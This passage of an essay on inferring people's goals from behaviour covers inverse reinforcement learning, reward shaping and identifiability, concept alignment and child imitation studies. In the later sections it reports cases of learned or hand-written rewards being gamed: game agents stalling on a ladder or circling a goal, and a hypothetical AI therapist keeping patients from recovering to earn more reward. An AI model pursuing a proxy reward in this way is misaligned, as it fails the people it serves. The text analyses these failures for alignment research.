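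Christiano asked how, on this definition, communicating a goal concept differs from communicating a goal. Yudkowsky answered that communicating a goal means communicating a goal concept to an agent that will then optimise for it. Christiano also asked whether the problem was just value learning for values that are simple, local and philosophically unproblematic. Yudkowsky agreed, provided "value learning" meant learning a criterion for preferring some outcomes to others.

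The difference does seem to lie in what the agent does with the concept. A burglar, the owner and a fire inspector may all have the same concept of an open workshop, but the burglar wants the workshop open, the owner wants it shut at night, and the inspector only records whether it is open. So an observer can have the concept, and know that the person has it too, without knowing whether the person wants what it describes.

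Christiano's question is still a good one, because giving a concept to a machine built to pursue whatever concept it receives also gives it the goal. Earlier in the discussion, he had complained that it is hard even to separate such problems until somebody roughly describes the whole system. Yudkowsky thought the idea of a goal concept was clear for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, but granted that a separate goal is harder to identify in a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

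An observer has to find out which of a person's thousands of concepts is guiding them now, and can't choose it for them. A classifier over states of the world also leaves out much of what makes something a sub-goal. "The key is in my hand" defines a set of situations clearly enough, but the person at the workshop wants to be in one of them only while they believe the door is locked and still want the drill.

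What a concept is *about* also matters more once an agent acts on it. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), also by Yudkowsky, describes a teacher who shows a machine some objects and says which are strawberries. The machine receives only patterns of pixels from a webcam. Likewise, if somebody who wants a cure for cancer shows the machine healthy patients, it receives only pictures of them. A concept of how strawberries look can work well for a program that only sorts photographs, but an agent that uses that concept as its goal might be satisfied with a good picture held up to the camera. Similarly, the person in the hall wants a drill to put up the shelf, and just seeing one would not be enough.

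### How much examples leave open

Even when a learner only has to sort things, many concepts fit the examples it is given. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) counts the possible concepts for black-and-white images 256 pixels on each side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept may include or exclude each image separately, which gives 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. However many labelled images a teacher provides, a vast number of concepts will fit all of them but differ in how they classify the next one. The learner must therefore favour some concepts over others before it sees any data, a preference that machine-learning researchers call its *inductive bias*.

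The essay retells a story, which may not be true, about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to detect camouflaged tanks. The network correctly sorted its training photographs and others the researchers had held back, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers' photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

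Yudkowsky's main target was a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train simple machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then make the result the basic motivation of more intelligent machines. Suppose a machine is trained on images of smiles, marked as positive, and of frowns, cats and a boat, marked as negative. It then encounters a microscopic smiley face built from molecules. The training data fit both a concept of a smile that includes this face and one that excludes it. Hibbard replied that a very intelligent machine would surely make a distinction that any person finds trivial. Yudkowsky answered that people find it trivial because they know what they want the machine to do. Someone with a different purpose, such as sorting artworks, might say that the *Mona Lisa* is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint.

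The boundary of a concept can depend on what somebody wants the concept for. New circumstances may even raise considerations that played no part when the teacher labelled the examples. Yudkowsky notes that a machine couldn't learn from pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks whether switching off a brain-damaged patient's life support is murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support.

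The large number of possible concepts shows only that a learner needs an inductive bias. A particular learner may still have a good one, and trained networks now sort ordinary photographs very well. The stronger argument is that a learned concept may fail in cases unlike the training examples, which an agent may create by its own actions. Consequentialist inference can help with these cases, because people also label examples for a reason. A learner that knew the army wanted to find tanks would have grounds to doubt that the labels referred to the weather, even though the weather matched the label on every photograph.

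Christiano thought a learner could also deal with new cases as they arise. In his essay on Arbital, he argued that a system pursuing something like "meaningful control" can keep collecting data and asking its users questions as its relations with them change, so it doesn't have to settle the boundary of the concept in advance. This works only if the system detects that a case is doubtful before acting on it. In another exchange, from March 2016, he proposed treating most such difficulties as parts of a learning problem and finding out by experiment which parts were hard. Yudkowsky (2016) worried that small systems might appear to learn a concept perfectly because the test resembled the training, and that the first test to reveal a problem might be one where failure would be unacceptable.

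### When the observer has the wrong concepts

An observer also needs concepts to describe a person's goals and circumstances. If the person is using different concepts, the observer can reason correctly and still infer the wrong goal. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) begins with someone standing in a bike lane, waiting to cross a busy road. An observer who assumes the person knows what a bike lane is might conclude that they are trying to get hit by a bicycle. An observer who considers that the person may not have noticed the lane, or may not know what it means, can conclude that they just want to cross.

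In the paper, a *construal* is a person's interpretation of a task in terms of certain concepts and what they imply about cause and effect. Someone whose construal includes the bike lane expects bicycles in it and cars mostly outside it. Thinking takes effort, so people often plan with a construal simpler than the real situation. Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) presented a later version of the work, under the same title, at a cognitive science conference.

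Ordinary IRL assumes that the person planned with the true *transition function* T, which gives the probability of each next situation after each action. Rane and colleagues let the person plan with a construed version, T̃, and infer it together with the reward function R from the recorded path ζ:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

They also give an upper limit on the harm from ignoring construals. Suppose one learner takes construals into account when it infers a policy and another doesn't. When both policies run on the real task, the difference between the total rewards they earn is at most

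γ |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁.

Here |R|max is the size of the largest reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The last factor measures how far the construed task differs from the real one, at the situation and action where the gap is largest. The limit rises steeply with γ. The fraction is 90 times the largest reward when γ is 0.9, and 9,900 times when γ is 0.99.

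Rane and colleagues describe this bound as tight, but it is of little use when a person mistakes an open doorway for a wall. The last factor then takes its maximum value, 2, and with γ at 0.9 the bound is 180 times the largest reward, even though the values of any two policies can differ by at most 20 times that reward. The bound allows a large error but doesn't show that one will occur, so the case for concept alignment rests more on the simulation and the experiment.

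The researchers imagined a woman called Alice who wants coffee and much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. If Alice doesn't know that some of the buildings are unlocked, she'll go to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows will wrongly conclude that she prefers the restaurant. In the grid version, the buildings are dark blue blocks, the unlocked passages are light blue "notches", and the two places are a pink and a yellow square.

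The test used three grids. In the hardest scenario, the walker prefers pink but treats every block as solid. Only one grid has a route to pink that doesn't use a notch, so the walker goes to pink once and to yellow twice. The standard IRL program confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow. The program that inferred construal and reward together correctly identified the preference for pink.

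A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a walker who thinks both squares are reachable goes to the preferred one 90% of the time, and a walker who thinks only one is reachable always goes there. At first, the observer considers the two preferences equally likely, and considers the walker equally likely to notice notches or miss them. The walker then goes to pink once and to yellow twice. If the observer assumes that the walker notices notches, the probability that the walker prefers yellow is 0.90. If the observer considers both possibilities, the probability that the walker prefers *pink* is 0.83. The two trips to yellow are weak evidence of a preference if the walker saw no other option, so the trip to pink counts for most.

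One hundred people watched replays of the same paths and judged whether the walker preferred pink to yellow. The proportions who judged correctly were as follows.

| Walker notices notches? | Walker prefers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pink | 99% |
| No | Pink | 70% |
| Yes | Yellow | 98% |
| No | Yellow | 98% |

Seventy per cent of participants got the hardest scenario right, unlike the standard program. Participants' judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of the program that modelled construals and at 0.76 with those of the standard one. These correlations rest on just four scenarios, so they are much weaker evidence than the 70% in the table. Participants also had to say whether the walker realised that it was possible to walk through notches. That question may have suggested an explanation that participants would not have thought of alone.

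The experiment also tests something narrower than the paper's title suggests. Rane and colleagues programmed in the one feature that a walker might overlook, and they accept that such a simple model would clearly be insufficient in real settings, which have countless features. The walker arguably lacks a belief, that the light squares are passable, more than a concept. The observer already has the concept of a notch and only has to consider that the walker may not be using it. An observer without the concept would be worse off, because none of the construals on its list would include that concept.

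Concepts also depend on goals. *States as Goal-Directed Concepts*, a 2023 workshop paper, points out that a hungry person tends to sort the objects in a room by whether they are edible, while a cold person may sort the same objects by whether they can produce heat. Theories of reinforcement learning, however, typically assume that the agent already has the right description of its situation. If a person's current goal affects which distinctions they draw, an observer has to revise its inferences about concepts and goals in light of each other, rather than settle on the concepts first.

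### What infants and children copy

Developmental psychologists have studied when children copy the form of an action and when they copy only what it achieves. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), Gergely, Bekkering and Király had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a light box by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this while her hands held a blanket around her shoulders, and others saw her do it with her hands free on the table. When the infants were given the box a week later, 69% of those who had seen her hands free touched it with their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

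The movement and its result were the same in both groups, and only the adult's alternatives differed. Sensitivity to alternatives separates goal inference from grouping by similarity. Gergely and colleagues reasoned that an adult who could have used her hands must have had some reason to use her head. An adult holding a blanket had an obvious reason that didn't apply to the infant.

Schwier and colleagues (2006) found the same pattern with a different task. They showed 12-month-olds an adult putting a toy dog into a house through the chimney. The infants were more likely to copy this when the door had been open than when it had been shut and the chimney was the only way in.

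Others have explained the head touch without assuming that infants reason about why the adult used her head. An infant who leans forward needs both hands on the table for support, and the adult with free hands had hers there too. Paulus and colleagues (2011) tested 95 infants in five conditions and concluded that whether infants could match the movement to one they could make themselves mattered more than whether it was efficient. Beisert and colleagues (2012) suspected that the blanket distracted infants from the head. When they changed how noticeable the surroundings were, the results were the opposite of what rational imitation predicts. The chimney study avoids the problem of body support, but a shut door may also attract attention. The head touch alone is therefore weak evidence that infants infer goals at that age.

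Children sometimes copy steps that achieve nothing. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward from a puzzle box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used it through an opening in the front to get the reward. When the box was opaque, both species tended to copy both steps. When it was transparent and they could see that the first step did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly skipped it, but the children still copied it.

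The chimpanzees behaved as if they kept only the steps that contribute to the reward. The children seem to have learned something more like a category, the way to open this sort of box, which includes the useless step. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) thought that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be causally necessary, because children kept copying even when told to leave out unnecessary steps. If so, the children infer the wrong purpose for the step. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) found that children protested when a puppet left out the useless step, which suggests that they took it for a rule about how to do the task. On that account, the children may understand that poking the stick into the top doesn't release the reward, but copy it because they want to do the task properly. An observer looking only at the reward would miss that goal.

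## When can a means be told apart from an end?

The children who copied the useless poke may have wanted the reward, the poke, or both. Similarly, the person who walks to the drawer may want the key only to reach the drill, or also for itself. Means and ends are easy to tell apart in chess because the rules define winning. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, that a programmer can give 1 to every won position, −1 to every lost one and 0 to all others. The queen then matters only as far as it helps to win. No such rules define what a person in a house wants, so the observer has only the behaviour to go on.

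Suppose the person's goal is the only thing the observer doesn't know. The person plans well and has true beliefs, and the observer knows how they plan, how patient they are, and what each action leads to.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, or any other constant, because no action is then worse than another and every policy is optimal, including the person's. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) mention a second way to make the person's policy optimal, which in its simplest version gives one point for each action the person would have taken and nothing for any other.

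An observer can dismiss these answers as empty, but others are harder to dismiss. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives a simpler form of Ng and Russell's condition for rewards that depend only on the situation. The reward in the present situation is then the same whatever the person does, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. What remains is

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every situation s and action a.

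Both sums run over the possible next situations s′, and V(s′) is the *value* of s′, the total reward the person can expect from there onwards. For a fixed policy, V is a weighted sum of the rewards, so if two reward functions both satisfy the condition, any positive mixture of them does too.

Suppose that walking carries no penalty and that the person gets a reward for every turn they have the key. Going to the drawer and then to the workshop is optimal, because carrying the key to the workshop doesn't reduce their reward. The same trip is optimal if the reward is for having the drill, so it is also optimal for someone who cares about both, in any proportion.

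Mistakes help the observer tell a means from an end. A noisily rational person with no preferences would act at random, so the observer can reject the zero reward as soon as the person shows any consistency. People make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so the frequency of mistakes is also evidence of how much the person cares, but only if the observer knows how noisy the person's choices are.

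### A bonus that changes nothing

One ambiguity survives even that, and it concerns sub-goals directly. Give each situation s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

As before, γ is the weight given to later rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this change, known as *potential-based shaping*, never alters which policies are optimal.

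To see why, add up the bonuses along a path that starts in s₀. The first is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, which counts for γ times as much because it comes a turn later, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and so does everything after them, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). (If the episode can end, the potential has to be zero wherever it does.) The total doesn't depend on the path, so

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

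Shaping lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. A noisily rational person chooses a with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). Shaping multiplies this by exp(−β Φ(s)), which is the same for every action in s and so cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. This person therefore also behaves as before, making each mistake just as often.

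For example, let Φ be 10 while the person holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.9. The bonuses are as follows.

| What the person does | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Takes the key | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Keeps it for another turn | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Puts it down | 0 − 10 = −10 |

Someone who takes the key gains 9, then loses 1 for every turn they keep it. If they put it down on the next turn, they lose 10, which is worth 9 now. If they keep it for ever, the losses are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which also adds up to 9. This reward function predicts exactly the same behaviour as one that leaves keys out. An observer who inferred it might still conclude from the large reward for taking the key that the person loves keys.

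Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a program that learns by trial and error makes the same updates whether it receives shaping bonuses or starts with higher estimates for situations with high potential. The potential is therefore more like a hint about where to look than an end in itself.

In the extreme case, the potential equals the value function V. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the value function of the altered problem is then zero everywhere. Each best action earns zero on average and every other action earns less, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would still go to the drawer, then the workshop, then the drill. The observer therefore can't tell a far-sighted person who wants the shelf from a short-sighted one who happens to like each step on the way.

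Cao and colleagues showed how much freedom this leaves. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and *any* value function v the observer cares to invent, there is exactly one reward function that produces both:

f(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where T is again the transition function. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n situations and k actions, the reward function has nk values. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves n values free, one for each situation. The behaviour shows the sum of what the person gets now and what they expect later, and the observer can divide that sum as they like.

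The ambiguity is harmless to an observer who only wants to predict the person, but it has two limits, one of which is patience. Suppose a machine takes over the bonuses in the table but is less patient, with a γ of 0.5. The rent on the key now adds up to only 1, so the machine gains 8 by taking the key and keeping it, even though the person never wanted the key for its own sake.

The other limit is that Cao and colleagues' formula attaches rewards to actions rather than results. An observer who uses it may record a bonus of 9 for reaching into the drawer, because in this house that produces the key. If somebody then moves the key to the hook, a machine with this reward function can keep reaching into the empty drawer and collect 9 each time without ever paying rent.

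### Leaving the workshop unlocked

A person who wants the key for itself gets a reward on every turn they have it and doesn't lose that reward later. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of walking robots, compares the same two arrangements. Direct shaping rewards the robot for how good its situation is, while potential-based shaping rewards it for improvement. Potential-based shaping adds the same total reward to every path from a given starting point. Wanting the key for itself adds more to paths on which the person has the key for longer, so it can change what they do.

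In the locked house, an observer may still be unable to tell whether someone wants the key for itself or only as a means of getting the drill. Someone who wants only the drill and someone who wants both have the same best route, which is to get the key from the drawer and then go to the workshop. An observer with an unlimited record of noisy behaviour could distinguish them, because the person who wants both would be slightly less likely to leave the key behind, but a real observer sees only a few actions, most of them sensible.

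One way to tell the two goals apart is to leave the workshop unlocked and let the person know. In the earlier model of the house, someone who wants only the drill then goes two steps left to the workshop, while someone who wants only the key still goes three steps right to the drawer. Even the first step is therefore evidence for one goal over the other.

A person who wants both the drill and the key would collect the drill first, because that takes seven steps in total and starting with the key takes eight. The observer therefore has to keep watching after the person has the drill. The detour to the drawer takes five steps, so the person will make it only if the key is worth that effort to them. The observer can estimate how much the person wants the key by moving the drawer further away until the person no longer makes the detour.

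The experiment removes only one use of the key, though. If the person still fetches it, the key is more than a means to today's drill, but they may want it to lock up afterwards or to lend to a sister. To show that the key is a final goal, an observer would have to remove every use the person might have for it, and there is no complete list of those uses.

### What several environments reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what different kinds of evidence cannot determine about a person's rewards in a single environment. The results assume a finite number of situations, unlimited data, and an observer who knows γ, β and the effects of each action.

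| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Every best action of an optimal planner | Any reward function with the same best actions, including all rescaled and shaped ones |
| Policy of a noisily rational planner | Shaping, and how the reward for an action is divided among its possible results |
| Recorded paths of a noisily rational planner | The same, plus the reward for anything out of reach |
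| Noisy choices between pairs of clips of behaviour | Only the reward for impossible events |

The rewards in the middle rows are less constrained than they seem. If an action has several possible results, behaviour depends only on their average reward, so the observer can raise one result's reward and lower another's as long as the average stays the same. A result that never occurs has no weight in the average, so it can have any reward. In the locked house, nobody ever walks into the workshop without a key, so the behaviour there is compatible with any reward for doing so, and an observer needs to know that reward once the door is open.

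The ambiguity doesn't matter if the machine will only act in the same environment, because any reward function with the same best actions will do there. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about shaping to continuous situations and actions, so the ambiguity isn't limited to small grids.

A second environment can remove it. Cao and colleagues considered two people with the same reward function but different transition probabilities, T and T̃, or different discount factors, γ and γ̃. (Their planners gain a little from keeping their choices varied, which makes them noisily rational in nearly the sense used so far.) A false bonus goes unnoticed in both environments only if it amounts to shaping in each. That requires two functions w and w̃, one for each environment, such that

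w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for every s and a.

Constant functions always satisfy this. If no others do, Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments *value-distinguishing*, and the two policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant. The constant doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choice. If no reward function fits both policies, the assumption that the two people want the same thing must be wrong.

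With n situations, w and w̃ have 2n unknown values between them. The constants are always a solution, so the observer needs 2n − 1 independent equations to rule out all others. Each action gives n equations, which is often enough in total, provided the actions have different effects in the two environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two environments and extends it to three.

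Unlocking one door falls well short of this condition. Nearly every action has the same result as before, so the potential that was high while the person held the key still cancels in both houses. Unlocking one door was enough to separate two particular explanations of the walk, but to recover the whole reward function, the observer would have to vary many more things, such as where the key is, what it opens and how far apart the rooms are.

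Watching people who differ in patience can also help tell a means from an end, because a patient person gives more weight to what the key leads to. But the observer has to estimate their patience correctly. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), a wrong discount factor (the measure of patience) can exclude the true reward function from the set that fits the behaviour. In its experiments with enough demonstrators, only a narrow range of discount factors allowed any reward function to fit them all, so the variety helped to determine both the discount factors and the reward function.

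The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward can transfer to new environments without being fully identified, if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent. (A transition matrix lists the probabilities of each next situation, and linear independence means that no environment's matrix is a weighted sum of the others.) *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not determine the reward a machine needs in another. It also gives a pair of environments in which a reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned in the second may not.

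This suggests choosing the environments deliberately. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter who picks suitable environments can identify a reward that depends only on the situation, up to its scale and an added constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses which environments to pick when demonstrations are hard to collect but environments are easy to change. It notes that an earlier method for designing environments learned more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than random choice did, but came with no guarantee.

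These theorems are sound, but their conditions are strict. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the inferred reward. The theorems also assume that the person wants the same things in every environment. But someone who finds the workshop unlocked may start to worry about burglars and want the key for a new reason.

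### When a machine treats a means as an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied what happens when a learner mistakes a means for an end. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it would do better to look for a healthier ice cream.

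They say that a learned reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

c r̂ + k = (1 − δ) r + δ V.

Here r is the true reward, which expresses the person's final goals, and V is the value of each situation under the best policy, measured relative to the long-run average. The numbers c and k only rescale r̂ and don't affect any choice. The *degree of conflation* δ is greater than 0 and at most 1. At δ = 1 the machine gets reward for being in promising situations, whether or not they lead to any true reward.

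Conflation resembles shaping with V as the potential, which was harmless. But shaping takes back the bonus when the agent leaves the promising situation or stays too long, while under conflation the agent always keeps it.

Their example has three abstract situations, which we can illustrate with a robot that puts up shelves. While the robot waits for a job, its reward is 0. On each turn that it is ready to work, a job arrives with probability ε. The robot then holds the drill, which annoys the household and has a reward of −1. It can next put up the shelf, for a large reward M, or keep holding the drill. After putting up a shelf, it returns to waiting.

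Marklund and colleagues use M = 20 and ε = 1/15 in their diagrams. With these values, a good robot waits 15 turns on average, holds the drill for one turn and has the shelf up for one, so its reward is 19 every 17 turns, or about 1.12 per turn. At worst, the robot holds the drill forever and gets −1 per turn. The table below includes the robot's reward with 15% conflation.

| | Waiting | Holding the drill | Shelf up |
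|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value, compared with waiting | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Learned reward (δ = 0.15) | 0 | 1.66 | 19.83 |

A robot that maximises the learned reward will never put up a shelf, and will get the lowest possible true reward. The learned reward still gives the shelf far more than anything else, and more than ten times as much as holding the drill. But a robot that puts up shelves now averages 1.26 per turn by the learned reward, while one that just holds the drill gets 1.66.

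With these numbers, conflation above about 13% has this effect. If a shelf is worth 1,000 and jobs arrive once in 1,000 turns, conflation of 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues proved that, in their example, if conflation stays above some fixed minimum, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the optimiser choose the worst policy.

The error is also easy to make. In a common method of training AI systems, people see two clips of behaviour and choose the better one. The learner assumes that they compare the total reward within each clip, apart from some noise. Skalse and colleagues' result that such choices leave almost nothing open depends on that assumption. But someone choosing between a robot that has just picked up the drill and one that has just put it down will probably think about what comes next. Marklund and colleagues model them as comparing

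(reward within the clip) + (value of the situation where it ends).

Marklund and colleagues proved that if each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same situation, and the comparisons link all the situations, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals V plus a constant, which completely conflates reward with value. In the robot's case, with ε at 1/15, this conflation produces the worst policy whenever a shelf is worth more than about 1.08, which is barely more than the annoyance of the drill. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value, which they expect to cause the same trouble.

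### Might the mistake do little harm?

One might reply that people value the key and the drill because they lead to things people want, so a machine rewarded for having them should end up doing the task much as a person would. Marklund and colleagues consider this hypothesis, and it has some merit. Engineers often reward intermediate steps because it makes learning faster. Evolution seems to have done the same, which is how biologists explain why animals want food and play for their own sake, although these contribute only indirectly to reproduction.

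The reply holds for the robot if new jobs arrive often enough. Suppose that one arrives on every turn that the robot is waiting, so ε is 1, and that conflation is complete. Under the learned reward, holding the drill gives 6.33 per turn and putting up one shelf after another gives 6.67, so the robot puts up shelves and the conflation does no harm. With M still at 20, the robot goes back to holding the drill once the chance of a job falls below about 93%.

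Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment dangerous. First, the machine can't often reach the person's real goal. Second, the machine can easily stay in or return to a situation that is promising but in itself worse than average. Many ordinary tasks seem to have both features, since a job can usually be finished only once, while preparation for it can go on indefinitely.

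Their clearest case from an actual system comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained a program on a reward function learned from people. It climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, because the learned reward was high at the top rung and the game would end once the program completed the level. In another game, *Private Eye*, the program moved back and forth under a suspect's window instead of catching him. That case is less clear, because the program sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed, so the learned reward may have been high for nearly catching him.

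Handwritten rewards have failed in the same way. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to its goal, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal. It gained reward by circling because it lost none when it moved away, and a potential-based bonus would have removed that gain.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. If the AI has learned to assign a high reward to each short success, it might keep asking patients to resist for only a minute, because a cured patient leaves and brings no further reward. The company would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step that would also need correcting.

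The reply is therefore wrong as a general claim, though the evidence doesn't show how often it is wrong. The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-situation example. Marklund and colleagues accept that learned rewards in real systems are unlikely to fit their definition exactly, and they leave a more general result to future work. The therapist example is hypothetical, and the program that got stuck on a ladder did no damage.

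Van Roy's lecture notes describe a possible remedy that he and Marklund proposed in 2024. The learner assumes that people judge a clip by its reward plus the value of the situation where it ends, and estimates the two separately. If people prefer the clip that ends with the robot holding the drill, the learner can then attribute that preference to what they expect to happen next. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate reward from value perfectly, and in environments like the robot's, a small remaining error is enough to make the robot keep holding the drill.

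## What if the person plans badly, holds false beliefs or acts from habit?

A second environment can help an observer tell a means from an end, but only if the observer knows how the person turns goals into actions, which real observers don't. Suppose the person opens two wrong drawers, takes out a torch, puts it back and leaves the hall without the key. They may have wanted the drill and forgotten where the key was. They may have wanted the torch and found that it didn't work, or changed their mind about the whole job. Each explanation combines a goal with a reason the person didn't achieve it, and the observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

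### Why better prediction doesn't find the mistakes

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable representation of a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this simplified task the *easy goal inference problem* and considered it wide open.

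The table doesn't mark mistakes, so it lists the search through the wrong drawers in the same way as the search through the right one. A machine can use the table unchanged to predict the person or to do a job as well as they do, but to do better it needs a way to identify which entries to change. Researchers usually prefer the model that predicts more accurately, but that doesn't help here, because a perfectly accurate model of the person reproduces their fumbling too and so leads only to mimicry. Christiano concluded that the model of the person's errors is the most important part of IRL, because it determines which behaviour the machine should keep or drop.

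Christiano doubted that anyone could write down an accurate model of human error. The usual models treat people as rational agents with some noise added, whereas human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. A principled account of what the brain optimises would probably give "reproductive success" as the answer, which doesn't help a machine infer someone's sub-goals. Progress in cognitive science might supply a better answer, but Christiano thought it more likely to show that the question was badly posed. He thought a simple error model was roughly right in narrow domains where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but he did not expect it to work for designing a city or running a company.

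An observer who assumes that people act optimally can explain away any mistake as a more specific preference. In his interview with Filan, Rohin Shah gave the example of such an observer watching somebody eat cake. If the same person also fastens their seat belt, the observer can conclude that they want to avoid violent accidents but don't mind dying of whatever cake causes. Filan objected that a person can care about a long life and still reasonably eat some cake. His objection also shows how hard it is to identify mistakes, since he and Shah had the same facts about the cake and still had to decide whether eating it was a mistake.

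### Planners and rewards that fit equally well

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), put the problem into a theorem. They treat a person's beliefs and biases as part of the planner, so that π = p(R), and call a planner and reward function *compatible* with a policy if together they produce it. The observer knows the whole policy and how the environment works. The theorem has two parts:

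- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner that produces π from at least one reward function, there is an R such that p(R) = π.

The second part is true by definition. The first is true because one possible planner follows π whatever reward function it receives. Complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. Watching them in more environments doesn't help, because an unrestricted planner can respond to each new environment exactly as the person did.

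The theorem would matter less if the unwanted pairs were all bizarre and complicated, but several are very simple.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the walk to the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π and ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | The person wants nothing and just behaves like this |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | The person wants each step for its own sake |
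| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | The person hates each step and always does what they hate most |
| The true planner, reversed | The true reward function, reversed | The person wants to be without a drill and is extremely bad at it |

The last row works for any pair (p, R). Let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. For example, a perfect optimiser with one reward function behaves exactly like a perfect anti-optimiser with the opposite one.

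All these pairs will always predict the same actions, but a machine trying to help the person would act very differently depending on which pair it accepted. If it accepted a reward of zero, it would have no reason to do anything in particular. If it accepted a reward for each step, it would copy the person, even opening the wrong drawers. If it accepted the reversed reward function, it would hide the key.

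Mindermann and Armstrong measure the possible damage by *regret*, the reward that a policy loses compared with the best one. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret possible. That greatest regret is the gap between the best and worst policies under some reward function R. The machine's regret under R is the amount by which its policy's reward falls short of the best. Reversing R makes the worst policy the best, so the machine's regret under −R is the amount by which its policy's reward under R exceeds the worst. The two regrets add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is half of it or more.

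### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. "They want the drill" seems simpler than "They hate drills and always fail to avoid them." Mindermann and Armstrong define the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows.

1. Take the simplest compatible pair (p, R), whatever it is.
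2. A short instruction to run p on R turns it into a program for the policy π.
3. A few more lines turn π into any of the top three pairs in the table. For the first, they amount to "ignore the reward and do this".
4. So each of those pairs is at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation there is.

Reversing a pair adds even less code, since it takes only two minus signs. These lengths depend on the programming language, and somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation has a one-letter name. The argument assumes a reasonable language, in which operations such as changing a sign or picking the largest number are short. Mindermann and Armstrong also consider measures that count running time as well as length, and expect the same problem.

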